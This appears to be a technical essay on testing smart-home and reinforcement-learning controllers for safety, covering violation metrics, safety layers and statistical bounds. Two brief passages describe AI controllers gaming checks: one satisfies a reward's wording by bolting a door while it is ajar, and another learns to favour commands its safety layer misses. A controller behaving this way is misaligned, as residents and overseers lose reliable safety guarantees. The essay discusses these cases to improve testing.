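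The scoring also hides rare events. A method had to reject more than 1% of a set's actions before the rejections counted as an alarm. Sets averaged 1,208 actions, so about 12 rejections could occur in a typical set without raising an alarm. That tolerance is reasonable for detecting altered software, but a safety test has to flag a door that unlocks for a stranger even once in 1,208 actions. In a second experiment, on the SmartThings simulator, IoTBox caught all seven alterations. Kang and colleagues had excluded sets that the simulator couldn't run and those on which IoTBox had already failed, so the perfect score is weak evidence of high recall.

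A deeper limit of mining is that it describes what a home does, whether or not the home should do it. In the three-app example, the third app unlocks the door on any change of mode, including the change to "away", and IoTBox includes that path in its permitted behaviour. A careful resident could spot the fault by reading IoTBox's rules, but the program does not flag it.

The problem is worse for learned controllers. A neural network has no written triggers to trace paths from, so a tester would have to mine its observed behaviour, including its recurring mistakes. Mining the older rules that the controller replaces gives a cleaner baseline, but then every improvement looks like a violation. Jarvis also uses a learned table of safe transitions. Mined behaviour is best used to find unfamiliar actions for the tester to review. The tester then writes a property for each dangerous one.

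### Judging the state before or after an action

Checking the same property at different times can give opposite verdicts. *Expat* (Yahyazadeh, Podder and colleagues) presents ExPAT, a safety layer for openHAB that blocks an app's action if the resulting state would break a property. *VetIoT* (Nafis, Chowdhury and Hoque, 2023), which tested several safety layers, describes PatrIoT as checking the current state instead. PatrIoT's own paper defines its check over a history that includes the state after the action, so the descriptions conflict. Checking the current state and checking the resulting state are worth comparing whichever description of PatrIoT is right.

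Take the property that the door is locked whenever the residents are asleep.

| State, with residents asleep | Command | Verdict from the state before | Verdict from the state after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | Unlock | Allowed | Blocked |
| Door unlocked | Lock | Blocked | Allowed |

Judging the state before the action gives the wrong answer in both cases. It lets the controller open a secure house and stops it from securing an open one. It does work when a property sets a condition on a command, such as "unlock the door only if somebody is awake", because the checker only has to test whether anybody is awake when the command arrives. The checker should therefore use the state after the action if the property forbids a state, and the state before the action if the property forbids an action.

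Whether a command is treated as a violation also depends on which properties are checked. In a case from Nafis and colleagues, an app had opened the living-room window, and a resident then switched on the air conditioner by hand. This violated a property that allows the window to be open only if the heater and air conditioner are off. When the home entered sleep mode, another app tried to turn off the television. ExPAT checked every property, found the window property violated, and blocked the command. PatrIoT and IoTGuard checked only the properties relevant to the television and would have allowed it. ExPAT's block was a false one because turning off a television doesn't affect the window.

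Because a violation checker doesn't have to block anything, it can record whether each property was true before and after every step. A change from true to false marks the start of a violation, and a change back marks a repair. If a property was already false before a command, that command did not start the violation, so the log can separate violations the controller caused from those already present, such as the one with the air conditioner.

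A controller must still respond to a violation it inherits, and a rule can require this by setting a deadline, such as five minutes to close the window or switch off the air conditioner. *Maverick*, by Mazhar, Li and colleagues, takes this approach to enforcement, using corrective actions that return the home to a safe state.

The tester must also define when a step ends. If a controller turns off the heater and opens the window in the same step, the home is safe once both commands finish, but a check run between the commands may find the window open with the heater still on. A few seconds of this overlap are harmless, and the property can allow them, but it must enforce the order of events when a lock should open only after the alarm system has confirmed who is outside.

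### Conflicts between properties

IoTGuard's list requires the door to be locked when the residents are out or asleep, and unlocked when there is smoke. If a fire starts while they are asleep, no lock setting satisfies both requirements, so every controller violates one of them. Similarly, a fire sprinkler needs the main valve open, but its water can set off a leak detector, and another property then requires the valve to close.

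Testers should look for such conflicts before running any episodes. ExPAT translates properties into logical formulas and checks their consistency with a solver, a program that decides whether formulas can be true together. For each situation that the controller can't change, testers should check whether some device setting satisfies every property. Checking only whether the properties can all be true together would miss the door conflict, because a locked door satisfies both door properties on a night without smoke. Three values of occupancy, with and without smoke, give six situations, and the door properties conflict in two of them: smoke while everyone is out, and smoke while everyone is asleep.

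Pradeep and colleagues resolve some conflicts by adjusting the operating rules. In their example, one rule opens a door to cool a room after the door has been shut for five minutes, and a security rule closes it after it has been open for three. Changing those times can remove the conflict. When a safety property conflicts with an operating rule, they block the rule's action. In other cases, somebody must decide in advance which side takes priority. IoTGuard has the user specify this. Otherwise, it enforces the first matching property or sends a prompt, but a prompt is of little use when people are asleep.

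Ranking by severity gives the tester a consistent answer. Danger to life can come first, followed by intrusion and serious damage, then nuisance. IoTGuard's list contains all three, since it also forbids the doorbell from chiming while the door is open. Under this ranking, fire outranks burglary, and the tester rewrites the lower property so that it no longer applies in a fire:

G ((away or asleep) and no smoke → locked)

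The tester should fix the ranking before seeing any results, because a later change could favour one controller. Reports should also list violations at each level separately, so that a hundred minor ones, such as chimes, don't outweigh a serious one, such as a locked exit.

Attackers may exploit the exception by faking a smoke reading to open the door. Requiring a second sign of fire would help. The sprinkler app in Yahyazadeh and colleagues' account of ExPAT waits for both smoke and a temperature above 135 °F (57 °C), but a slow fire can fill a house with smoke long before the temperature gets that high. The checker can avoid this dilemma because it can read from the simulator whether the smoke is real. It records a violation if a false reading causes the controller to unlock the door, and a more severe one if the controller keeps the door locked in a real fire.

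### Keeping the checker independent

If the safety layer and the checker use the same list of safety properties, a result of zero violations shows only that the layer works as programmed. The layer blocks every action that breaks a listed property, and the checker checks only for those violations, so neither would detect a hazard missing from the list.

Sharing information causes the same problem even if the lists differ. Nafis and colleagues found a case in which IoTGuard let the water valve close while the sprinkler was fighting a fire. IoTGuard's server received information about events only when an app was about to act, and no app had responded to the smoke. The server therefore had no record of the fire and allowed the valve to close. A checker that used the same records would have missed the violation. Nafis and colleagues built their own version of IoTGuard from its published description,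 so the original may not have this fault, but any checker that relies on a safety layer's records can make the same kind of error.

A training reward is a subtler source of dependence, because a controller can learn to satisfy the wording of a property without removing the hazard. Suppose the reward subtracts a point if the bolt is not extended by 11 p.m. A controller could avoid the penalty by extending the bolt while the door is ajar. A checker that uses the same property would report no violations, but one that tests whether the door is both shut and bolted would report a violation every night.

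The checker will cover some of the same hazards as the reward and the safety layer, since all three concern fires and burglars. It is independent if different people write its properties, starting from the residents' worries, and if its code reads the true state of the simulated home. The developers should not see the full list of properties while they train or tune the controller.

Testers also need to test the checker. For each property, they can script one episode with a known violation and another with a harmless lookalike, such as vacation lighting in an empty house. The checker's precision and recall on these episodes show whether it can distinguish the two.

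## Counting violations and stating how sure the count is

To compare controllers, the tester has to reduce the violation checker's log to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can reverse the ranking.

Suppose three controllers each run the example home for ten simulated days, and the only violations are times when the front door is unlocked while everyone is out or asleep. Controller A has ten one-minute violations, all on the same day. Controller B has a single one-minute violation every day. Controller C has one violation, which lasts eight hours.

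| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with any violation | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Violations per day | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of time in violation | 0.07% | 0.07% | 3.3% |
| Longest violation | 1 minute | 1 minute | 480 minutes |

C has the fewest violations per day and is by far the worst on time.

### What each measure is for

The share of episodes with any violation is the simplest measure:

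share of episodes = episodes with at least one violation / all episodes

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses the share of episodes that contain a violation, measured over 100 evaluation episodes. This measure suits hazards where a single violation causes most of the harm, such as letting in a burglar. But the share depends on episode length. If 1% of hours contain a violation, and the hours are independent, then 21% of days do, so shares from hour-long and day-long episodes are not comparable.

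Violations per simulated day avoids that problem because it divides by time:

violations per day = number of violations / simulated days

The violation count depends on what counts as one violation. A faulty lock that opens and closes ten times in ten minutes could count as one violation or ten, so the tester needs a rule for merging violations that occur close together in time, and should set this rule before the first run.

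For hazards that get worse the longer they last, such as a disabled smoke alarm, the share of time matters more:

share of time in violation = time steps in violation / all time steps

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula and a second measure, the largest violation at any step. Neither measure shows whether the violations were consecutive. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. The longest unbroken stay in the zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other. The paper proposes measuring the longest run of violations as a fraction of the episode. In a home, sixty separate minutes without a smoke alarm are usually less dangerous than one unbroken hour, because a fire has less time to grow unnoticed.

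Some violations are also worse than others at any length. A severity-weighted total multiplies the number of violations n at each level k by a weight w:

severity-weighted total = Σ wₖ nₖ

In *CommandFence*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues rate the states of a home from 0 to 3. A light left on in an empty house is at level 1, an open window with the camera off while the residents sleep is at level 2, and an unlocked door while they sleep is at level 3. The levels serve mainly to separate risky states from harmless ones. A tester who used them as weights would treat three forgotten lights as equal to one unlocked door, which few residents would accept. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 are more plausible but just as arbitrary. If a reader wants a single total as well as the separate counts, the tester should check whether the controllers' ranking changes with the weights.

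Severity can also mean how far a quantity went past its limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) averages this excess over only the episodes with a violation, so a controller can improve and still get a worse score. If a controller lets the pipes fall 1 °C below their limit on nine nights and 10 °C below on a tenth, the average excess is 1.9 °C. Preventing the nine smaller violations raises the average to 10 °C, because only the tenth night is still counted.

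The last measure divides by the number of chances the controller had to fail:

violations per opportunity = number of violations / occasions when the property could fail

If a controller fails to lock the door on one departure in twenty, a household with four departures a day will have a violation every five days on average, while one whose members go out together once a week will have one every twenty weeks. The rate per departure is 5% in both, so the tester can apply it to a household with different habits. Counting opportunities also shows when a count of zero violations is uninformative. If nobody went out or fell asleep during a week, that week did not test the door property.

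### Bad days behind a good average

Controllers A and B both average one violation a day, so a report that gave only the mean would make a home with nine quiet days and one terrible one look the same as a home with a brief lapse every day. A tail measure separates them by averaging only the worst episodes. The usual choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, run 100 test episodes, sort their costs from lowest to highest, and average the top ten:

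CVaR₀.₁ = (C₍₉₁₎ + C₍₉₂₎ + … + C₍₁₀₀₎) / 10

The cost C of an episode can be the number of violations, the minutes in violation or a weighted total. With ten days of data instead of 100 episodes, the worst tenth is one day, so CVaR₀.₁ is 10 violations for A and 1 for B.

Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a limit of 25, but its CVaR₀.₁ is 100. They also measured five standard safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on three tasks in which a simulated robot moves among hazards. In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also had a mean over the limit, so they would have failed on the mean alone. The ninth had a mean of 19, but a cost of 139 in its worst tenth of episodes. This one case shows that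 a policy can have a mean within the limit and still have a dangerous tail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Many safety properties in a home allow no violations. With a limit of zero, CVaR is within the limit only if every episode has no violations, so it adds nothing to the pass/fail decision. It still helps describe how bad the failures are, provided the tester also reports the worst single episode. If the door stays unlocked for 480 minutes on one night and the other 99 nights have no violations, CVaR₀.₁ is only 48 minutes, because it averages the bad night with nine clean ones.

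### Violations during learning and after it

A reinforcement-learning controller may commit most of its violations before it has learned anything useful, and a test of the finished policy leaves all of them out. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, made mistakes during learning part of the comparison between algorithms. Besides the cost of the trained policy, researchers could report a cost rate for the whole of training:

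cost rate = total cost during training / number of training steps

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also reports separate cost rates for training and the final test. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, and its main comparison gives the cost per episode relative to a limit.

Current work mixes the two approaches. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, score each finished policy on 128 episodes and add a cumulative violation for the training period:

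cumulative violation = 1 / (d (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here d is the cost limit, C(t) is the episode cost of the policy after t training steps, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to its end, T₁. A result of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. In a task where a humanoid robot had to stay under a speed limit, all four methods compared finished training within the cost limit, but the measure showed that three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than 100% on average.

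*CSPO* (2026) reports how often training goes over the limit and how long it takes to recover, but counts only after the first 30% of training.

Neither of these measures suits a controller that learns in an occupied house. Cumulative violation divides by the limit, so it is undefined when the limit is zero, and skipping the first 30% leaves out the period when the controller has learned least. The older cost rate has neither problem. If each minute in violation counts as one unit of cost, this rate is the share of the learning period that the residents spent at risk.

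Violations during learning hurt nobody if all the learning takes place in a simulator. The tester should then test the finished policy exactly as it will run. If the installed controller still takes occasional random actions, some of them will switch off the smoke alarm, and a test with the exploration rate ε set to zero would record none of these violations. If the controller keeps learning after installation, its policy will no longer be the one that passed, so the tester has to repeat the test on later versions.

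### Missed violations and false blocks

Many homes will have a safety layer between the controller and the devices, and it can fail in two ways. A missed violation is a dangerous command that the layer lets through, and a false block is a legitimate command that it stops. Each needs its own denominator:

miss rate = missed violations / all commands that would cause a violation

false-block rate = false blocks / all legitimate commands

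The rates of missed violations and false blocks are informative only together, because a layer can avoid all misses by blocking everything and avoid all false blocks by blocking nothing.

CommandFence is a safety layer that intercepts the commands smart-home apps send from a phone and tests them in a simulated copy of the home's current state. After each simulated command, a neural network picks the human activity, such as going to sleep or leaving home, that it predicts will lead to the most risk, and the simulation applies that too. If the risk level reaches a threshold at any point, CommandFence drops the commands. Otherwise, it passes them to the real devices. It could therefore block a command to open a window even when the resident is at home, because the resident might go out.

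To train the network, Xiao and colleagues put 38 sensors and devices in one apartment and then in another, while three volunteers lived in each for seven days. They recorded 232,315 states. They tested how well the network judged 1,000 states at each risk level.

| True risk level | Judged correctly (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no risk) | 763 |
| 1 | 840 |
| 2 | 866 |
| 3 (most dangerous) | 983 |

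The overall accuracy of 86.3% applies only to this artificial mix, in which three-quarters of the states are risky. Most commands in a real home are harmless. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 commands lead to risk-free states and ten lead to states at level 3, and that the layer blocks anything it rates above level 0. At the error rates in the table, it would stop all or nearly all of the ten dangerous commands, but also about 235 harmless ones, so residents would probably switch it off within a day.

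Xiao and colleagues also ran CommandFence on 553 official SmartThings apps. It flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed that 34 of them could cause a risky state, a precision of 77%. The miss rate is unknown because they report no check of the 509 unflagged apps. On two sets of apps that other researchers had deliberately made faulty or malicious, CommandFence flagged all 17 faulty apps and seven of the ten malicious ones. The three it missed leak information from the phone without changing anything in the home, so they fall outside what it models. Neither set contains harmless apps, so these tests can't be used to measure false blocks.

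The layer added an average delay of 0.1675 seconds over 20 apps, which hardly matters for a heater or a lock.

### Scoring the controller with and without its layer

The tests of CommandFence evaluate the layer on its own, using commands from apps. Someone testing a learned controller also needs to count the controller's violations with and without the layer. The count with the layer describes what residents would experience, and the count without it shows how much they depend on the layer.

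In 1,000 simulated days, one controller might attempt 200 dangerous commands, of which its safety layer misses 1%, while another attempts five, of which the layer misses two. Both finish with two violations. But if the layer crashes, or somebody disables it because it blocks safe commands, the first controller will carry out forty times as many dangerous commands as the second.

Multiplying the controller's attempts by the layer's miss rate does not reliably predict how many violations occur when the two run together. A controller that trained behind a layer may have learned to favour commands that the layer fails to recognise. Blocking a command also leads the home into states that the controller would not have reached alone. After a block, the controller might try the same thing another way, or wait indefinitely for a window to close. A false block can itself cause a violation, for example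 by stopping the command that would have locked the door.

The same trained policy should run on the same scenarios with and without the layer, because retraining it without the layer would change two things at once. With little extra work, a third run can have the layer record what it would have blocked while letting every command through. Comparing that record with the independent violation checker's results gives the miss rate and the false-block rate directly.

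### What zero violations proves

Suppose the controller finishes 600 simulated days with no violations. Its true violation rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure may simply not have come up. Let p be the probability that a day contains at least one violation. If the days are independent, the probability that all n days are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. At any higher rate, a clean test would have been less likely than one in twenty. Taking logarithms gives

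n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 600 days without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/600, or 0.5% of days, which is about 1.8 days a year. This is the highest rate that is plausible given the test results, not an estimate of the actual rate.

| Clean days in the test | Upper bound on violation days | Per year |
|---|---|---|
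| 100 | 3.0% | 10.8 |
| 600 | 0.50% | 1.8 |
| 1,092 | 0.27% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1 |

To claim fewer than one violation day a year, a tester needs about 1,092 clean days, or roughly three years of simulated time. The hundred episodes common in research, even if all are clean, are consistent with nearly one violation day a month. A single violation in 600 days raises the upper bound from 0.5% to about 0.8% of days, or 2.9 days a year.

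The same arithmetic applies to CommandFence, a safety layer that missed none of the 17 faulty apps. With so few cases, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 16%.

The calculation assumes that the tester draws the test days independently from the same mix as the days the controller will meet. Several common practices break this assumption:

- In a deterministic simulator, running a deterministic controller through the same scenario 600 times gives one result, not 600.
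- Sixty days in each of ten simulated houses are not equivalent to single days in 600 houses, because a fault in one layout can recur on all sixty.
- If a developer fixes a violation and runs the same 600 days again, the clean result shows that the fix works on those days. A new bound needs new days.

Rare emergencies need separate tests. Six hundred ordinary days will probably include no fire, so the tester learns almost nothing from them about how the controller handles one. The tester can instead stage 600 different fires and count how many lead to a violation. If none do, the controller fails in at most 0.5% of fires like those in the test, and the tester can combine that figure with an outside estimate of how often homes catch fire.

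This kind of calculation doesn't work for attacks, because they don't arise by chance. A tester also can't use failures found by deliberate search to estimate how often failures occur on ordinary days.

### Intervals and repeated training

When there are violations to count, the result needs an interval. Six violation days in 600 is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%. For minutes in violation or CVaR, where no simple formula applies, the tester can use the bootstrap, which draws a new set of episodes at random from the ones in the test, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If every episode was clean, the tester needs the 3/n bound instead, because every bootstrap draw would also be clean and the interval would shrink to zero.

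All of these intervals describe one trained policy. Training involves chance, including in the network's starting values and the actions it tries, and researchers control this with a number called a seed. The same algorithm with a different seed produces a different policy, which may be less safe. If a company trains one controller and installs copies of it in every home, testing that controller is enough. A claim about the training method, or about a controller that each home will train afresh, requires testing policies trained with several seeds.

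Suppose three training runs produce policies with violations on 1%, 2% and 6% of days. The mean is 3%. The usual 95% interval is

mean ± t × s / √k

where k is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation between them (2.6 percentage points here), and t is a multiplier that is large when there are few seeds. For three seeds t is 4.3, and the interval runs from −3.6% to 9.6%. A negative violation rate is impossible, so the tester can conclude little more than that the average is probably below 10%. Ten seeds with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to between 1.1% and 4.9%.

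Tomilin and colleagues measured this effect by training eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over rewards and costs, the distance from the mean to the edge of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They used ten seeds for their main results, and the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30%. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

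Averages over seeds can also hide a dangerous policy. If nine policies never commit a violation and the tenth commits one every day, the average is 10% of days, a rate that none of the ten policies has. A household gets one policy, so the tester should report each seed's result, or at least the worst. Even if all ten policies pass, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a policy that fails the same test, by the exact form of the zero-violation bound.

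## Measuring functionality and comparing controllers on both scores

A controller with no violations may still leave residents cold, waiting or paying too much. The tester therefore has to define functionality as carefully as violations, and decide how to rank controllers that score well on one and badly on the other.

### What to measure

Task success is the share of requests and scheduled jobs that the controller completes. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as complete. If a resident asks the controller to turn off the lights in four rooms and it misses one room, strict scoring gives 0% and partial scoring gives 75%.

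Energy use is power added up over time. *ThermalSim* (2017), which describes a simulator for heating and cooling, gives the formula

E = Σ P(t) × τ / 3600

where P(t) is the power at each reading and τ is the number of seconds between readings. A 1-kilowatt heater that runs for five hours, with a reading every minute, produces 300 readings and a total of 5 kWh.

Cost is the energy used in each interval times the price at that time, summed over all intervals, so two controllers can use the same energy and have different bills. Some tariffs also charge for peaks. Under one Belgian contract, a household pays €3.50 for each kilowatt of its highest quarter-hour average in the month, with a minimum charge for 2.5 kilowatts. If a controller charges a car while the oven is on and the load averages 9 kilowatts for a single quarter-hour, that month's peak charge is €22.75 above the minimum.

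For comfort, degree-hours combine the size of a temperature error with its duration:

degree-hours = Σ max(0, T_low − T, T − T_high) × Δt

Here T is the room temperature, T_low and T_high are the edges of the comfort band, and Δt is the length of each interval in hours. If the band starts at 20 °C, one hour at 14 °C and six hours at 19 °C both score 6, although residents would complain much sooner about the first. Also reporting the largest deviation distinguishes the two cases. Only occupied hours should count, because a good controller lets an empty house cool. *ThermalSim* uses a simpler measure, the percentage of occupied time in which the room is uncomfortable.

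Delay is the time from a request, or an event such as a resident's arrival, until the home reaches the right state. The tester should record the time limit as the delay for unfinished requests. Otherwise, a controller that leaves difficult requests unfinished looks faster than one that completes them slowly.

Manual overrides, in which a resident reverses or corrects the controller, are good evidence of dissatisfaction. But a low count is weak evidence of comfort, because residents who are asleep or can't find the setting make no corrections.

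To count devices changed unnecessarily, the tester can run the same scenario without a controller and compare the results. Any device unrelated to the task that ends up in a different state counts as a side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents small test environments for reinforcement learning, warns that this comparison fails when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. For example, if a resident has left the oven on and the controller switches it off during an unrelated task, the comparison counts that as a side effect. The tester needs to list such welcome changes for each scenario and exclude them from the count.

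The effort of building and running the controller matters too. *Evaluation methodology of Model Predictive Controllers for building's energy systems* (2025) suggests recording how much historical data a controller needs and how long its calculations take. Ruddick found in his doctoral thesis, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), that control programs reduce bills in electrified Belgian homes, especially those with poor insulation, solar panels or a car charger. On average, though, the savings did not yet cover the cost and effort of installing the programs.

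Combining all of these into one functionality score requires weights, and the right weights depend on the household. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) simulates two extreme types of occupant, one who cares only about the heating bill and one who cares only about comfort, who would rank the same controllers differently. *FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021) points out that preferences also vary within a home, since one person may be sleeping while another does housework. If one resident has zero degree-hours of discomfort and another has eight, the average of four doesn't show who is cold, so each resident should have a separate comfort score.

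### Choosing baselines

The size of a saving depends on the baseline. Suppose a house uses 20 kWh a day with a constant temperature setting, 15 with a timer that lowers the heating at night, and 14 with a learned controller. The learned controller saves 30% compared with the constant setting but only 7% compared with the timer.

A controller that does nothing is the simplest baseline. It shows what happens when devices keep their settings and residents manage by themselves, including violations that come from inaction, such as a door that nobody locks. Almost any controller will beat it on functionality, so it shouldn't be the only comparison.

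The household's existing rules are more relevant, because the learned controller would replace them. BOPTEST makes this comparison easy because, according to *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023), a tested controller overrides the signals of the built-in one. But a built-in controller may be easy to beat. *ThermoForce* (2026) reports that its predictive controller reduced discomfort by 33–84% and energy use by 4–9% compared with BOPTEST's own controller, over three two-week periods. Compared with another predictive controller, the paper claims only that its energy use was competitive.

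Comparing a learned controller with a tuned optimiser shows whether learning adds anything to ordinary engineering. The usual choice of optimiser is model predictive control, which uses a model of the home to predict the results of possible plans over the next few hours, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then plans again with new measurements. A fair comparison gives both controllers the same sensors and training scenarios, and similar time for tuning.

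In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each kind of controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant temperature setting, and after adjusting for the weather, the optimiser reduced the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% (95% interval 4.4–30.9%) and the reinforcement-learning controller reduced it by 20.9% (2.6–38.3%). These intervals overlap too much to tell which controller saves more. The reinforcement-learning controller also kept the house cooler, and the residents reported discomfort three times, so some of its savings probably came from providing less heat. But Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing it in another house would take about six days of work, compared with nine for the optimiser.

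The last baseline is an optimiser with perfect foresight, which receives the actual future weather, prices and household behaviour. It couldn't be used in a real home, but in simulation it estimates the best achievable result. If the rules already come within 2% of that result, even an excellent learned controller can improve on them only slightly.

### A trial in which rules matched optimisation

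*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning ...* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) compared four controllers on real electrical equipment. Nobody lived in the four test homes, which were reproductions of a house's electrical circuit, each with a real battery, solar panels and grid meter. Electric heaters, following recorded data, drew power in place of household appliances and a charging car.

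Each controller decided every 15 minutes how fast to charge or discharge the battery and how fast to charge the car:

- The rules stored surplus solar power in the battery, used it when the house needed power, and charged the car immediately at full speed.
- TreeC, a machine-learning method, tried a million candidate decision trees in simulation and kept the cheapest. The tree for one house charged the battery when electricity was near its lowest price of the day.
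- The optimiser forecast the household load, solar output and car use, then planned around the known electricity prices.
- The reinforcement-learning controller first learned to copy the rules from three months of data, and then continued learning during the trial.

The houses had different batteries and solar panels, so a controller that stayed in one house might have won because of that house's equipment. Ruddick and colleagues therefore moved the controllers to different houses every day at 15:00, with all the batteries full. Four controllers can occupy four houses in 24 ways, and each arrangement ran twice, for 48 days in total. All the houses had the same appliance load and car-charging sessions. A separate routine ensured that the car reached its required charge, so no controller could save money by undercharging it.

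| Controller | Measured cost (€) | Simulated cost (€) | Energy over the grid limit (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 171.7 | 166.6 | 408.4 |
| Decision tree (TreeC) | 171.7 | 169.9 | 27.1 |
| Optimiser | 172.8 | 157.8 | 295.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 216.1 | 208.6 | 593.9 |

The first three controllers' costs are within €1.1 (0.6%) of each other. An optimiser with perfect foresight, simulated on each controller's own days and houses, cost between €137.9 and €139.5. That €1.6 range reflects how expensive each controller's days and houses were to serve, and it is larger than the gap between the three controllers, so their order is not meaningful. All three cost well above the optimiser, so matching the other two does not show that the rules were close to the best possible.

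In simulation, the optimiser was clearly the cheapest of the four, and coding errors explain much of the difference from its results in the real houses. After a meter failure, for example, it received the previous day's solar readings in the wrong order, forecast sunshine at midnight, and charged the car too fast. When Ruddick and colleagues reproduced its three known errors in the simulator, its cost rose from €157.8 to €165. The decision tree was trained on data from January to March but ran from April to June. In one house, it charged the battery from the grid as it had learned to do in winter, which was a poor choice in spring. Replacing that part of the tree with the simple rule would have saved €10.5.

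Reinforcement learning cost about 25% more than the others. It was still exploring, and each house provided only 12 days of experience. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that it might take two years to match the optimiser, at an extra cost of about €334 per house. They assume steady improvement, but in one of the four houses the controller did not improve during the trial.

All four controllers used the same safety layer. Every five seconds, the layer checked whether a controller's proposed settings would draw more than 9.2 kilowatts from the grid. If they would, it replaced them with the closest settings within the limit. For example, if the appliances need 3 kilowatts, the battery is empty and there is no sun, the layer cuts car charging from 7.4 kilowatts to 6.2. The rule-based controller triggered the layer most often, because it emptied the battery early and then had to charge the battery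 and the car at the same time.

The layer's model of the equipment was wrong in several ways. Some batteries stopped supplying power at a low charge, which their documentation did not mention, so the layer relied on power that was not available. The optimiser's model had the same error. The layer also ignored reactive power, which adds to the current in the wires without doing useful work. Ruddick and colleagues corrected this halfway through the trial, after circuit breakers tripped.

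They excluded 19 other days from the comparison because of equipment faults, missing data and tripped breakers. On two of these days, the main breaker of one house tripped because the load was too high for too long. Excluding such days is reasonable when comparing bills, but a safety comparison should include them, because the grid limit is meant to prevent overloaded breakers.

The rules and the decision tree led to the same bill, but the last column of the table shows that the rules exceeded the grid limit by 15 times as much energy as the decision tree did.

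### Four ways to combine the scores

Choosing a controller is easy when one is better on both scores. The choice is harder for the invented results below. Each controller ran for 1,000 simulated days, and savings are relative to doing nothing.

| Controller | Energy saved | Violation days per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 12 |
| Rules | 8% | 3 |
| Learned | 22% | 40 |
| Learned, with safety layer | 17% | 5 |

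A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for each violation day:

score = percent saved − w × violation days

The weight w is the number of percentage points of savings that the tester would give up to avoid one violation day in 1,000.

| Controller | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1.2 | −6 | −60 |
| Rules | 7.7 | 6.5 | **−7** |
| Learned | **18** | 2 | −178 |
| Learned, with safety layer | 16.5 | **14.5** | −8 |

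Each weight produces a different winner. This method always gives an answer and makes the exchange rate between savings and safety explicit, but few people could say whether their own rate is 0.1 or 0.5. The tester can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the range over which each controller wins. The learned controller wins for weights below 0.14, the layered one from 0.14 to 4.5, and the rules above 4.5. A reader who is sure only that a violation day matters more than 0.2 percentage points of savings and less than 4 can then choose the layered controller.

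A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fifth controller saves 12% with four violation days. It saves more than the rules and is safer than the layered controller, but no value of w gives it the highest score, because it outscores the rules only if w is below 4 and the layered controller only if w is above 5.

The second method sets a limit on violations and picks the controller with the highest functionality within it. This is the form that the constrained Markov decision process gives to training. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the constrained version adds a limit on cost. In the notation of Bui and colleagues, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

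J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that expected cost. The cost C could be 1 for each step in violation and 0 otherwise.

The tester should remove the discount factor γ when scoring a finished controller. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a violation five hours into the night counts for only 5% as much as one at the start.

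With a limit of 50 violation days per 1,000, the learned controller ranks first. The layered controller ranks first at a limit of 10 and the rules at a limit of 4, but none of them meets a limit of 2. A limit suits hazards for which a household, insurer or regulator has already decided what risk is acceptable, and it prevents large savings from compensating for a dangerous controller. But safety beyond the limit doesn't improve a controller's rank, so with a limit of 10, a controller with nine violation days ranks above one with none if it saves slightly more.

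Whether a controller passes also depends on chance. The layered controller had 5 violation days in 1,000, which is within the limit of 10, but the 95% upper bound on its underlying rate is about 10.5 per 1,000 days. A tester who requires the upper bound to be within the limit would reject it and choose the rules, whose bound is about 7.8. If the layered controller ran for another 1,000 days with the same violation rate, its bound would fall to about 8.5 and it would pass.

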